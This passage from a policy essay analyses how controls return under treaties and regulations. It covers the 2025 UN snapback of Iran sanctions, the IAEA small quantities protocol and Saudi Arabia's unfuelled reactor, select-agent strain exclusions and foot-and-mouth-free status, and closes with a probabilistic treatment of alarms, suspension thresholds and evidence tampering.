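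Iran also sent the Europeans a plan for dealing with the uranium. Under the plan, as described in Axios' *UN Security Council moves to impose "snapback" sanctions on Iran*, the United States would first promise not to attack again, and Iran would start removing the material from the ruined facilities. Once the material was out, the Security Council would lift all sanctions and abolish the snapback. Only then would Iran begin diluting the uranium to 20%, and when it finished, the United States would lift its own sanctions. European diplomats thought the plan was not serious, because they would have given up their leverage before Iran had diluted anything. Araghchi said that he and the French had made progress on a framework but that France could not get American approval.

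Meanwhile, South Korea, which held the Council presidency in September, submitted the draft to continue the relief, as the procedure required. On 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to Mishra (2025) in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*.

The draft fell five votes short, so it would have failed even if no country had a veto. The Western powers voted against it, and Axios reported that they had "effectively vetoed" it, but a permanent member's vote against a text is a veto only if the text would otherwise pass.

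The outcome still depended on the Council voting on whether to keep sanctions lifted, rather than on whether to reimpose them. If it had voted on a normal resolution to reimpose sanctions, and each member had taken the same side, the resolution would have received exactly the nine votes it needed, but Russia and China would have vetoed it. In 2025 the mechanism therefore let a majority prevail that two permanent members would otherwise have overruled. It could also have let one permanent member overrule the other fourteen members, but that did not happen.

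Russia and China tried once more on 26 September. Their draft would have moved the end date by six months, to 18 April 2026, with the possibility of a further extension, and urged everyone to resume negotiations. The vote was again four in favour and nine against, with two abstentions. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025) records some of the reasons. Slovenia's representative wanted precisely defined conditions on any extension, and Sierra Leone's complained that the draft contained no concrete steps with deadlines for restoring access and reducing enrichment. Both governments were in effect asking for a conditional extension instead of the unconditional one in the draft.

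The old sanctions returned at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September, which was midnight GMT, so Davenport gives the date as 28 September. The day before they returned, Russia's ambassador told the Council that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback".

### Was the notice valid?

Russia and China argued that the three European states had lost their rights under the deal by breaking it. They could not reuse the argument that nearly everyone had made against the Americans in 2020, because the Europeans, unlike the Americans, had never left the deal. At a Council meeting in March 2026, Russia's ambassador accused all four Western countries of "chronic violations" of the deal and of Resolution 2231, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* (2026). The previous September, Araghchi had similarly blamed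 the American withdrawal and the Europeans' failure to take effective action to uphold their own commitments. These complaints have some merit. In October 2023, for example, the Europeans kept sanctions that they were due to lift under the deal, citing Iran's breaches.

France's representative replied that his country had never violated its obligations. The text of the resolution also supports the Europeans. It requires the complaining state to be a participant and to believe that there is significant non-performance, but it doesn't require that state to have met all its own obligations. The principle Russia used in 2020 has a respectable history outside the resolution, and it is related to UNIDROIT's rule against relying on a condition that one has brought about in bad faith. But if any earlier failure by the complaining state cancelled its notice, the clause would almost never work, because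 most parties to a difficult agreement will have failed at something after ten years.

Iran also called the process "procedurally flawed". The JCPOA contains its own procedure for settling disputes, and the participants agreed that a notice to the Council should describe the complaining state's good-faith efforts to exhaust it. Egan and colleagues noted that the Europeans said they had tried both diplomacy and the dispute procedure without success, while their critics deny that they ever completed the procedure. I think this is the better of the two objections, if "exhaust" has its usual meaning. However, the Council's resolution only "encourages" participants to settle matters that way, and does not require them to do so before the thirty days begin.

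Russia and China now rely most on the argument that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, so the Council has finished with the Iranian nuclear issue and the old sanctions have ended permanently. In September 2026 Russia's delegation objected to the Council's agenda because, in its view, the item no longer existed, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). France answered that the old resolutions had returned three weeks before the expiry date. If the notice was valid, France must be right, because paragraph 9 cancels the expiry once the old sanctions are back. The argument about the date therefore succeeds only if one of the objections to the notice does.

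The UN Secretariat did not act on the American notice in 2020, but it has treated the European one as effective. Its press service described the sanctions as "automatically reimposed", and Secretary-General António Guterres proposed experts to monitor them. In October 2026 the American ambassador, Mike Waltz, pointed out that the UN's website lists the sanctions as active (JNS, *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*, 2026). This is good evidence of how UN officials read the resolution, but they cannot impose their reading on Russia or China. Resolution 2231 does not name anyone to settle a dispute about the notice, so each government has in practice decided for itself whether the sanctions bind it.

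### Iran and the inspectors

Iran had warned in 2015 that it would stop carrying out its commitments under the deal if the sanctions returned. By 2025 it had already stopped carrying out most of them, but it announced that it would also suspend the Cairo arrangement it had made with the IAEA less than three weeks earlier. It did not carry out a threat to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections.

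It is hard to say how much the snapback contributed to what came next. The IAEA had already withdrawn its inspectors because of the bombing by the end of June 2025, two months before the European notice. A second war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes. Iran's mission in Vienna has since said that normal inspections "cannot and will not resume under abnormal circumstances" and blames the attacks, according to Tabnak's *Iran lashes out at IAEA BoG resolutions, rejects inspection*. The Cairo arrangement might have collapsed anyway, but the return of sanctions gave Iran a reason to drop it and has not brought the inspectors back.

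On 27 October 2026 Grossi told the Security Council that Iran was still withholding the information and access he needed to verify its declared nuclear material, including the 440 kg. *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (News, 2026) reported that the only exception was the Bushehr power station. Russia and China had voted against holding the meeting but could not veto it, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes, and they lost 11 to 2 with two abstentions.

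Grossi was there because the IAEA's board had referred Iran to the Council in September, for the first time in twenty years. Observers saw the referral as largely symbolic, since Russia and China could veto any new sanctions, according to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access* (2026). The reversed vote could restore only the measures of 2006 to 2010, and only once, so a government that wants further measures must now win an ordinary vote.

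### The rules came back without their enforcers

The old resolutions imposed sanctions and set up two bodies to supervise them. The 1737 Committee, named after the resolution that created it, oversees the sanctions and has a seat for every Council member. A panel of independent experts investigates violations and reports on them. On paper, both bodies returned in September 2025 along with the sanctions.

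A prohibition can take effect without any staff, so a government that accepts that the asset freeze is back can order its banks to apply it the next morning. A committee, however, needs a chair and a panel needs members, and people have to agree on whom to appoint. Resolution 2231 reversed the vote on the sanctions themselves but left these appointments under the usual rules.

Russia and China made use of this. The Council's members failed to agree on who would chair its committees in 2026, which left the Iran committee, which was supposed to report to the Council every ninety days, without a chair and unable to work (The National, 2026). In March the United States, as Council president, held a meeting of the full Council on the subject instead, and urged members to press Moscow and Beijing to let a chair be appointed. Pakistan's representative proposed separating the Iran committee from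 the others so that the dispute would stop holding up all of them.

The panel did no better, spending its whole first year without any experts. Its members can take up their posts only by consensus (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*), and diplomats told The National that China and Russia had rejected the eight candidates the Secretariat proposed in April 2026.

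The panel's mandate came back with Resolution 1929, one of the six old resolutions, and was due to expire on 26 September 2026. The United States proposed a one-year extension. On 17 September, eleven Security Council members voted for it, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed it. A single veto was enough to end the panel, whereas Russia and China had needed nine votes to stop the sanctions from returning in September 2025 and got only four.

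British officials say the sanctions remain "fully in force" and bind every UN member. They may well be right about the law, but a ban is easier to break without independent monitoring. The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that Waltz told the General Assembly on 1 October that Russia had transferred fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles to Iran in late 2025. If so, the transfer presumably broke the restored arms embargo. The panel would have been the obvious body to investigate, and without it other governments must decide how far to trust an American claim about two American adversaries.

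Another problem is that governments must freeze the assets of people and companies that the UN listed before the 2015 deal, and many of those companies have probably closed, moved or changed their names since then. The committee is supposed to keep the lists current. After the September veto, the American delegation told the Council that it would focus on getting a chair appointed and the lists updated, according to Anadolu Agency.

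Some of this would probably have happened without a snapback. A Russian veto ended the UN panel on North Korea in March 2024, although the Council had imposed those sanctions in the ordinary way. NDTV (2026) reported that the United States also complains of delayed or refused appointments to the panels for Yemen and the Central African Republic. But sanctions that return by default are especially vulnerable to such obstruction, because they can come back against the wishes of governments whose consent the enforcing bodies need.

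The drafters could have dealt with much of this in 2015. They could have kept the committee and panel in existence during the relief, with a small staff and few duties, so that nobody would have to recreate them during a dispute. They could also have let the Secretary-General appoint the experts if the committee did not agree within a month, and made the experts' mandate last as long as the sanctions. Russia and China might have refused these terms. Nobody seems to have been keen to preserve the committee and panel either, and Spain's ambassador told the Council on the day of the vote that he would be happy to see the 1737 Committee disappear.

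Governments that accept the snapback are now trying to enforce the sanctions themselves. In June 2026 eight states, including Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, called on all UN members to implement them (Arab News, *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile*, 2026). The G7 countries renewed their own commitment that November (Daily Excelsior, *G7 countries call on Iran to resume cooperation with IAEA*). Waltz has announced a monitoring panel outside the UN and invited other countries to join, but has not explained how it will work. Several governments set up a similar team after the North Korean panel closed. Such a team can publish evidence without Russia's permission, but all its members are likely to come from one side of the dispute, and Russia and China will find it easy to dismiss its findings.

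## When do controls return without any fresh vote?

Under self-executing reversion, controls return without a notice, which the return of sanctions on Iran required, or a committee's decision, which an early halt to ivory sales requires. Such clauses cover small stocks of nuclear material, weakened germs, and countries free of certain animal diseases.

### Countries with very little nuclear material

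States that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which lets the IAEA check that they are not diverting nuclear material to bombs. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), usually called INFCIRC/153, is the model for these agreements. Part I contains the basic promises, and Part II sets out working procedures, such as how a state accounts for its nuclear material, what it reports and when inspectors may visit.

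Most of Part II is a waste of effort in a country whose only nuclear material is a little depleted uranium in hospital equipment. In 1974 the IAEA therefore published a standard "small quantities protocol", which is added to the agreement and suspends most of Part II. By the time the Board of Governors revised the text in 2005, 76 states had such a protocol in force, according to the IAEA.

The suspension lasts "until such time as" the state crosses one of two lines. One is a set of quantities, which the protocol borrows from the model agreement's rules on exemptions: one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined, ten tonnes of natural uranium, or twenty tonnes of thorium. (Depleted uranium counts towards the ten tonnes or has its own limit of twenty, depending on how depleted it is.)

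The one-kilogram limit is weighted by enrichment, because highly enriched uranium is more dangerous. For uranium enriched to 20% or more, the state multiplies the weight by the enrichment, so a kilogram at 90% counts as 0.9 kg. Below 20%, it multiplies the weight by five times the square of the enrichment. Reactor fuel enriched to 4% counts for only 0.8% of its weight, so a state could hold 125 kg of it before reaching the limit.

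The other threshold concerns facilities, such as reactors and enrichment plants. Under the original protocol, a state crossed it when it had nuclear material in a facility, and it had to tell the IAEA six months before bringing the material in. A government could build an entire reactor and keep the lighter treatment, as long as it did not fuel the reactor.

Once a state crosses either line, the rest of Part II applies without a vote by the Board or a finding by inspectors. The state and the IAEA still have to agree on "subsidiary arrangements" that set out how the procedures will operate at each site. The advance notice is meant to leave time for this.

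The Board decided in 2005 that the protocol had become a weakness in the safeguards system. IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006) contains the revised version, which moves the second line much earlier. The suspension now ends when a state decides to build a facility or authorises one, and a state that already has or plans a facility cannot get a protocol. The revised version also suspends less. The state must send an initial report of its nuclear material, and the IAEA can make ad hoc inspections to check it and special inspections if it finds the state's information inadequate. Only routine inspections and some accounting procedures remain suspended until the trigger is met.

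Neither version has a provision for restoring the looser controls once they have ended. A state that crossed a threshold and later shipped its material abroad would presumably have to negotiate a new protocol, and the Board now approves only the revised text.

The Board could not impose the revised text on states that already had the old one, because any amendment needs the state's agreement. Cyprus, Mongolia and Oman were among those that switched only between July 2024 and June 2025, according to the IAEA. In 2024 fifteen states still had the original version, and the IAEA drew no conclusion about whether their nuclear material was in peaceful use. With a self-executing clause, the parties don't have to reach agreement after something goes wrong. But if they choose the wrong trigger, they need agreement to correct it, and here that has taken about twenty years.

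### Exempted nuclear material

A state under full safeguards can also ask the IAEA to exempt particular material. Paragraph 36 of INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to agree if the material is a few grams in a measuring instrument, is in recoverable form in a non-nuclear use such as making alloys or ceramics, or is plutonium containing more than 80% of the isotope plutonium-238. Paragraph 37 lets the state exempt other material, provided the exempted total does not exceed the limits described above "at any time".

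Under paragraph 38, safeguards must apply again to exempted material if someone is going to process or store it together with safeguarded material. The likely reason is that once the two are in the same tank, inspectors can no longer tell whether a shortfall came from the safeguarded part. IAEA accountants call this return to safeguards "de-exemption" and record it as an increase in stock, just like an import.

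Under US rules for its Caribbean territories, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) forbids licensees to store exempted material with safeguarded material. Licensees also may not export exempted material until the NRC tells them that safeguards apply again, so the controls return before this risky step.

Paragraph 14 has a similar rule for material that a state withdraws for a permitted military use, such as submarine fuel. Safeguards stay off only while the material is in that use, and they apply again as soon as it returns to peaceful activity. In the meantime, the IAEA learns the total amount and composition of the material but has no right to classified details of its military use.

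### Weakened germs

The United States keeps a list of dangerous germs and poisons, called select agents and toxins, which includes Ebola virus, the plague bacterium and ricin. The Federal Select Agent Program, run by the health and agriculture departments, regulates who may possess, use or transfer them.

Scientists can often do their work with a weakened, or "attenuated", strain. Under eCFR's *HHS select agents and toxins*, the current federal rules, the health secretary may exclude such a strain from control after determining that it does not pose a severe threat to the public. If anyone then manipulates the strain in a way that restores or enhances its virulence, it becomes a select agent again. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, all the rules then apply, including the need for approval before certain high-risk experiments.

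An exclusion is otherwise permanent, and getting one takes some effort. *Review of Requests to Exclude Attenuated Strains of Select Agents*, by Smith, Gangadharam and colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), covers 79 requests made between 2003 and 2017. The CDC approved 60 and refused the other 19, most often because the applicant had too little data to show that the strain or toxin was weak enough.

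Applicants are also asked how often the mutation reverses naturally and how hard it would be to engineer the virulence back. Some plague bacteria, for example, lack a whole loop of DNA that they need to cause disease, and the CDC treats them as irreversibly weakened.

These questions matter because excluded strains get little monitoring. Laboratories outside the program can use them, so a laboratory that restores a strain's virulence may be the only one to know. The clause also mentions only manipulation. A strain that regained its virulence by chance would arguably no longer be the strain the government excluded, but the clause does not address this. The program relies mainly on having rejected unstable strains at the start.

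A researcher who never has more than 1 mg of botulinum toxin or 1,000 mg of ricin is outside most of the rules without having to apply. But anyone who passes the toxin on must check who the recipient is and why they need it, and keep a record. The health department can inspect those records without notice, so it has some chance of finding a problem that nobody has reported.

### Countries free of foot-and-mouth disease

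Foot-and-mouth disease spreads fast among cattle, pigs and sheep, and many governments restrict imports of meat and live animals from countries that have it. The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH), an intergovernmental body, keeps a list of countries free of the disease. Under its Terrestrial Animal Health Code, an outbreak suspends a country's disease-free status without any vote. Importing governments make their own rules, but they pay close attention to the list.

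On 10 January 2025 Germany confirmed its first outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease since 1988, in a small herd of water buffalo in Brandenburg, near Berlin. The whole country lost its disease-free status, although vets had found the virus in only one herd. Several countries, including Britain and South Korea, barred German pork.

A country that kills the infected animals and does not vaccinate can apply to recover its disease-free status three months after disposing of the last one, provided surveillance finds no further infection. The wait is generally longer if the country vaccinates and lets the vaccinated animals live. A country can also draw a containment zone around the outbreak and recover its status outside the zone sooner. Germany did this, and WOAH restored its status outside the zone on 12 March, after about two months, and inside it on 14 April.

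Germany lost its status without a decision by WOAH, but needed one to get it back. WOAH's experts had to accept Germany's evidence before either date.

Government vets have a reason to keep quiet about an outbreak, because their country loses exports when they confirm one. But the government probably has more to lose by hiding an outbreak than by reporting it, because sick animals are hard to hide from farmers and neighbouring countries, and delay lets the disease spread.

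### What the cases have in common

| Lighter treatment | What ends it | Who observes this | What returns | How fast | How to regain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small quantities protocol, original text | Material above the limits, or any nuclear material in a facility | The state | The rest of Part II, including all inspections | At once, with notice in advance | No route in the text |
| Small quantities protocol, 2005 text | Material above the limits, or a decision to build a facility | The state, with some IAEA inspections | The rest of Part II, including routine inspections | At once, with notice as soon as the state decides to build | No route in the text |
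| Exempted nuclear material | Processing or storage with safeguarded material | The state and its licensees | Safeguards on that material | Before anyone mixes the two | A new request to the IAEA |
| Excluded strain of a select agent | Manipulation that restores or enhances virulence | The laboratory | All the select-agent rules | At once | A new application, with data |
| Foot-and-mouth-free status | An outbreak | Government vets | Trade restrictions on animals and meat | At once | Usually a three-month wait, then an application to WOAH |

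Each condition is a narrow question of fact that someone can usually answer by weighing something, running a laboratory test or visiting a building site. Nobody has to judge whether a breach was "significant", as in the Iran resolution, or whether harm to elephants is "proven".

Controls also return regardless of fault. Germany lost its status without anyone having to show that a farmer or official had done something wrong, and a laboratory that restores a strain's virulence by mistake is under the same rules as one that does so deliberately. This makes restoring controls less insulting, which may be part of why governments accept it. It also covers accidents like the flooded warehouse in the rat-poison example.

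The stricter rules also already apply to others. At the end of 2017 the CDC supervised 238 registered organisations under the select-agent rules, so one more laboratory would have added little work. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024. The Iran sanctions, by contrast, returned with nobody in place to monitor them.

None of these clauses has a threshold gap in the strict sense. WOAH's waiting period has a similar effect because it prevents a country from going on, off and back on the list in successive weeks. The small quantities protocol prevents repeated switching by having no return route. A laboratory whose stock goes from 999 mg to 1,001 mg and back will move in and out of the ricin rules, but it controls its own stock and can easily leave a margin.

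### Saudi Arabia's empty reactor

Somebody still has to notice that the triggering event has occurred, and under the small quantities protocol that is mainly the state itself. The original text was especially weak because it let a state hold small amounts of nuclear material without reporting them and gave the IAEA no right to send inspectors to check that the amounts were small. It even suspended special inspections, which are meant for cases where the IAEA doubts what a government has told it.

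Saudi Arabia signed a protocol on these terms on 16 June 2005. Western governments had lobbied against it, but the IAEA said the kingdom qualified because it reported no plans for nuclear arms and no significant stock of nuclear material, according to VOA's *Saudi Arabia, IAEA Reach Agreement Limiting Nuclear Inspections*. At a meeting that month, the Board agreed that such protocols were a weakness, according to the Arms Control Association, an American group that supports stronger controls. The Board changed the standard text three months later, too late to affect the Saudi agreement, which took effect in 2009 with the old wording.

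In 2014 Saudi Arabia told the IAEA it planned to build a research reactor on the outskirts of Riyadh. When satellite images of the Argentine-built project later caused alarm, Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, said there was nothing secret about it, according to The News International's *IAEA asks Saudi Arabia for safeguards on first nuclear reactor*. The decision to build would have ended the suspension under the 2005 text, but the suspension continued under the IAEA's agreement with Saudi Arabia because the reactor had no fuel.

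The IAEA spent years asking Saudi Arabia to give up the protocol. In 2023 the energy minister announced that the country would do so, according to The Algemeiner's *Saudi Arabia Says It Plans Tougher IAEA Checks on Its Nuclear Activities*, and the government made a formal request in July 2024. The IAEA's *Agreement between the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia and the International Atomic Energy* (2024) records that the protocol ended through an exchange of letters that took effect on 31 December 2024. Saudi Arabia already had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and the change brought its suspended parts into operation, though news reports often describe it as a switch to a comprehensive agreement.

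The reactor was complete but still had no fuel in September 2026, according to the Arms Control Association (2026). The automatic trigger had therefore never operated. The controls returned because Saudi Arabia agreed to them, ten years after the IAEA learned of the reactor. The kingdom's wish to buy foreign reactors and reach a nuclear agreement with the United States probably helped persuade it.

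Saudi Arabia did report the reactor, so this was not quite the failure one would expect from self-reporting. The problem was that the drafters had chosen fuel as the trigger, even though a half-built reactor is already good evidence that a country's nuclear programme is no longer negligible. A trigger has to be easy to observe and early enough for the returning controls to be useful.

The Saudi case also qualifies the claim that the stricter rules were already staffed, because the IAEA had inspectors but the kingdom still had much to build. *Small Quantities Protocol to Comprehensive Safeguards Agreement* (Ahmad, 2024) lists an effective national system for accounting for nuclear material, a first inventory, trained people, and import and export controls among the main tasks. If Saudi Arabia had suddenly crossed one of the lines in 2015, the full rules would have legally bound a government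 poorly prepared to follow them. A better clause would require the state to maintain a basic accounting system during the suspension. The 2005 text partly does this by requiring the initial report.

Self-reporting is a bigger problem for sites that a state does not declare, and ending the protocol only partly solves it. Inspections under a comprehensive agreement cover places with nuclear material, which in practice usually means places the state has declared. To look more widely, the IAEA needs an Additional Protocol, a separate agreement that 144 states have ratified and Saudi Arabia has not. The Arms Control Association says there is no evidence that Saudi Arabia has broken its obligations. But it also says that a US government assessment sent to Congress in August 2026 records that the country denied reports of a uranium-processing plant built with Chinese help and declined to comment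 on reports of an undeclared site near al Uyaynah.

The nuclear agreement that the United States and Saudi Arabia signed in July 2026 does not require an Additional Protocol either. A companion agreement would let the IAEA visit on 24 hours' notice, but only at sites where the two countries cooperate. In September 2026, the IAEA's head said work was under way on something close to the Additional Protocol on some points, according to The Express Tribune's *'KSA mulls granting more powers to IAEA'* (2026).

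## Who should decide that a condition has failed, and on how much evidence?

Foot-and-mouth disease suits an automatic trigger because a laboratory can identify the virus. Most safeguards are harder to judge. Inspectors may see only some of the warehouses, monitoring systems raise false alarms, and governments that want different answers will interpret the same result differently. Someone therefore has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to restore the controls.

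### Four possible deciders

An automatic measurement, such as the inspectors' count of rat poison, is the fastest way to decide that a condition has failed. But the members chose what to count and how, so the measurement can favour one side, and everyone knows in advance which number to manipulate. It also leaves no room for common sense, so a count of 60% brings the controls back even if a software fault produced it.

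An aggrieved party can act almost as quickly and may know more than any outsider. But it has its own interests, and nobody else can check what it really believes. *Enforcing International Trade Agreements with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Park 2009) models two countries that can secretly restrict imports from each other, each with only an unreliable private signal of what the other is doing. If a country can start a punishment based on its own signal, the choice of punishments is limited to those that give it nothing to gain by lying. If a neutral third party announces a finding instead, both countries see the same signal and can use punishments of any length, including short ones that hit only the offender. This helps even if the third party is no better informed than the countries, but Park's numerical comparison suggests that the benefit is likely to be large only when the signals are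 fairly accurate.

An expert body can provide that neutral finding, though it takes longer and somebody has to appoint the experts. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has careful rules for appointing them. Under its *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994), three panellists normally hear a case. They serve as individuals, their governments may not instruct them, and citizens of the countries in dispute cannot sit unless both sides agree. If the two sides don't agree on panellists within 20 days, either can ask the Director-General to choose them. The Iran sanctions panel had no such rule and spent a year without members. The WTO process takes time, since a complainant must normally allow 60 days for consultations, or 20 in urgent cases, before it can ask for a panel.

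A vote of the parties is usually the slowest method and the easiest to block. Governments also tend to vote with their allies and trading partners. But a vote lets the parties consider circumstances the drafters never thought of, such as a rat infestation that makes it a very bad time to restrict rat poison.

| Decider | Speed | Likely bias | How someone could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic measurement | At once, when the figure is out | The choice of what to measure | Withhold or falsify data |
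| One aggrieved party | Days | Its own interests | Dispute its right to complain, or press it to keep quiet |
| Expert body | Weeks or months | The experts' backgrounds, and whoever appoints them | Refuse to appoint experts or admit inspectors |
| Vote of the parties | Often the next meeting | Alliances and trade | Gather enough votes |

### What the default is worth in votes

If a decision needs *q* votes out of *N*, members who want to change the default need *q* votes, while members who want to keep it need only *N* − *q* + 1 to block the change. Making the return of controls the default therefore reduces the number of votes needed to restore them by 2*q* − *N* − 1. With forty members, the reduction is one vote under simple majority, 13 under a two-thirds rule and 39 under unanimity. In the Security Council, reversing the default also changed which side could use a veto.

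WTO members decide disputes by consensus, so it matters a great deal whether consensus is needed to proceed or to block. A panel goes ahead unless there is a consensus against it, and the complainant can prevent that consensus by itself. *Adoption and Implementation of Reports* explains that members similarly adopt a panel's report within 60 days unless a party appeals or there is a consensus to reject it. Under the earlier GATT system, the losing country could block a report by refusing to join a consensus in favour.

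The exception for appeals turned out to be a serious weakness. The United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which could no longer hear appeals after December 2019. A country that lost a dispute could then appeal anyway and leave the report unadopted. Reversing the voting rule at one step achieves little if a party can still block another step.

When the European Union tightened its budget rules, it reversed the default for only the second of two votes. Under *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), as originally adopted, the European Commission could recommend a fine of 0.2% of GDP for a euro country that had not corrected an excessive deficit. The fine took effect unless a qualified majority of the Council of national ministers rejected it within ten days. But the Council first had to decide, by an ordinary vote, that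 the country had failed to take effective action, and ministers could use that vote to protect a colleague.

### How much one alarm proves

Suppose that a defence fails in 2% of quarters. A test catches 90% of those failures, but it also raises a false alarm in 5% of the quarters when the defence is sound. If the test raises an alarm, the chance that the defence has failed is only 27%, much lower than most people would guess.

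To see why, take 10,000 quarters. The defence fails in 200 of them and the test catches 180. It is sound in the other 9,800, and the test raises a false alarm in 490. That makes 670 alarms, of which 180 are real. Bayes' rule puts the same calculation in general form:

P(failure given alarm) = (0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.018 / 0.067 ≈ 27%

Now run a second, independent test after each alarm. It confirms 162 of the 180 real failures and only about 24.5 of the 490 false alarms, so two alarms mean a failure 162 times out of 186.5:

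P(failure given two alarms) = (0.02 × 0.90²) / (0.02 × 0.90² + 0.98 × 0.05²) = 0.0162 / 0.01865 ≈ 87%

Requiring both alarms raises the share of failures missed from 10% to 19%, because only 0.90 × 0.90 = 81% of failures set off both. If a committee took "proven", the word in the ivory annotation, to mean 95% certain, even two alarms would not be enough. A third alarm would raise the certainty of failure to about 99%, but the clause would then miss 27% of failures.

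All this depends on the tests being independent, meaning that an error in the first doesn't make the same error in the second more likely. Two laboratories that examine the same contaminated sample are not independent. If the second test repeated half of the first one's false alarms, two alarms would mean only a 40% chance that the condition had failed. Repeating a test also doesn't help with some kinds of uncertainty. Downs, Rocke and Siverson, in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, distinguish imperfect intelligence from deliberate misrepresentation, disagreements about interpretation, and governments' imperfect control over their own people. A second laboratory may help with imperfect intelligence, but it can't resolve a disagreement about what the treaty means.

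The 2% can also change if parties can choose whether to keep up their safeguards. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) models an inspected country that decides whether to cheat and an observer that decides whether to accuse it. In one example, a better test reduces the chance of cheating from 53% to 12%. Yet when the better test signals guilt, the observer should be only 50% sure that the country cheated, compared with 63% under the worse test. The better test is more reliable, but the country is now much less likely to have cheated in the first place. If treaty members find that their expensive new monitoring still gives ambiguous results, the reason may be that it is deterring cheating.

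O'Neill's model includes only one test and a simple choice between cheating and complying, and he offers it for insight rather than prediction. With different payoffs, a better test slightly increases cheating because the observer becomes more cautious about making accusations.

### Suspending first and confirming afterwards

An alarm with a 27% chance of indicating a real failure may well justify a temporary suspension, even though it is poor grounds for convicting anyone. Suppose that a real failure does 100 units of harm a month, that confirmation takes a month, and that suspending the lighter treatment for that month prevents this harm but does 10 units of its own. Waiting for confirmation would do 27 units of harm on average (27% of 100), compared with 10 for suspending, so it is better to suspend first.

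In general, let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real, *H* the harm that a suspension would prevent before confirmation arrives, and *C* the loss that the suspension would cause. Suspending causes the loss *C* whether or not the alarm is real. Waiting causes the harm *H* if the alarm is real and none if it is false, or *pH* on average. The members should therefore suspend before confirmation if *pH* > *C*, or equivalently if *p* > *C*/*H*. Here, any alarm that is more than 10% likely to be real justifies a suspension.

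Waiting is better than suspending if failures are rarer. If the defence failed in 0.5% of quarters rather than 2%, an alarm from the same test would mean only an 8.3% chance of failure. The expected harm from waiting would then be 8.3, less than the 10 for suspending. Waiting is also better at the 2% rate if a suspension can stop only a third of the harm, because the expected harm it prevents falls from 27 to 9.

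The rule also applies when the second result arrives. If it confirms the alarm, the probability that the condition has failed is 87%, and the suspension should continue. If it is clean, the probability falls to 3.7%, the expected harm from lifting the suspension is 3.7 units a month, and the members should lift it. An exporter with sound safeguards would suffer a needless suspension about once every five years, but over 10,000 quarters the suspensions would cause 6,700 units of loss and prevent 18,000 units of harm.

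Different steps may call for different deciders. An automatic measurement can start the suspension, since speed matters more than certainty at that point, and experts can then decide whether the failure was real. A deadline for the experts protects the exporter, but the suspension should not lapse if the exporter delayed them by keeping them out. The members can vote on questions that require political judgment, such as how to let the exporter back in.

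### Where to set the lines, and how often to look

Most safeguards get better or worse by degrees, so the members also need to choose the level that counts as failure. Suppose they downgrade the poison when locked stores hold at least 95% of the stock, and six quarterly readings are 96%, 94%, 96%, 93%, 95% and 92%. If the controls returned whenever the share fell below 95%, the poison would change lists five times after the first downgrade. With a threshold gap, in which controls return only below 85%, it would stay on List B throughout. A reading of 84% would return it to List A, where it would stay until the share reached 95% again.

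With a gap this wide, coverage could stay at 86% for years, leaving 14% of the stock unprotected instead of the 5% that the members accepted. One remedy is to give the exporter a year to get back to 95% if coverage falls below that level but stays above 85%.

The gap should also be no wider than necessary. If measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two percentage points, a country whose true coverage is 95% will get a reading below 89% about once in 740 quarters. A line at 89% would therefore prevent nearly all switching caused by measurement error. A ten-point gap makes sense only if true coverage sometimes dips without much harm, or if changing lists is very expensive.

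Failures also do harm before anyone notices them. If tests take place at the end of each quarter, a failure that starts at a random moment will, on average, have lasted a month and a half and done 150 units of harm by the next test. Suspending first prevents the next 100 units, but not those 150. If the test misses the failure, the failure continues for another three months and does 300 more.

Monthly tests would cut the average wait to about two weeks. But if each test had the same 5% rate of false alarms, about 14% of quarters in which the condition held would contain at least one false alarm. More frequent testing therefore works best when an alarm triggers a temporary suspension that causes little disruption. It could be intolerable if every alarm returned the poison to List A for three years.

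### Tampering with the evidence

Some parties gain from reversion and others gain from hiding a failure. If a rival manufacturer sabotages enough counts to double the false-alarm rate from 5% to 10%, the chance that an alarm reflects a real failure drops from 27% to 16%. It drops by the same amount if the exporter instead hides half of the failures the test would have caught, because either kind of tampering halves the ratio of the hit rate to the false-alarm rate. But the rival's tampering doubles the number of needless suspensions, while the exporter's leaves the public exposed to more than half of all failures.

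The evidence needed may depend on who benefits from a report. An exporter that reports its own failure is probably telling the truth, since it loses its market by doing so. A competitor's report of the same failure deserves a second test. The EU's 2011 regulation also allows fines of up to 0.2% of GDP for governments that misreport their deficit or debt, whether deliberately or through serious negligence, and lets the Commission inspect their accounts. The Commission has used these powers in Spain, where it investigated the manipulation of statistics, according to a 2015 Commission report listed by Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation.

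Such a penalty has to be large enough that a purely self-interested exporter would do better to report a failure than to hide it. If an exporter would lose 50 from reversion and has a one-in-four chance of being caught hiding a failure, the penalty for hiding it must exceed 150 on top of the reversion itself.

### Why parties might punish someone they believe is innocent

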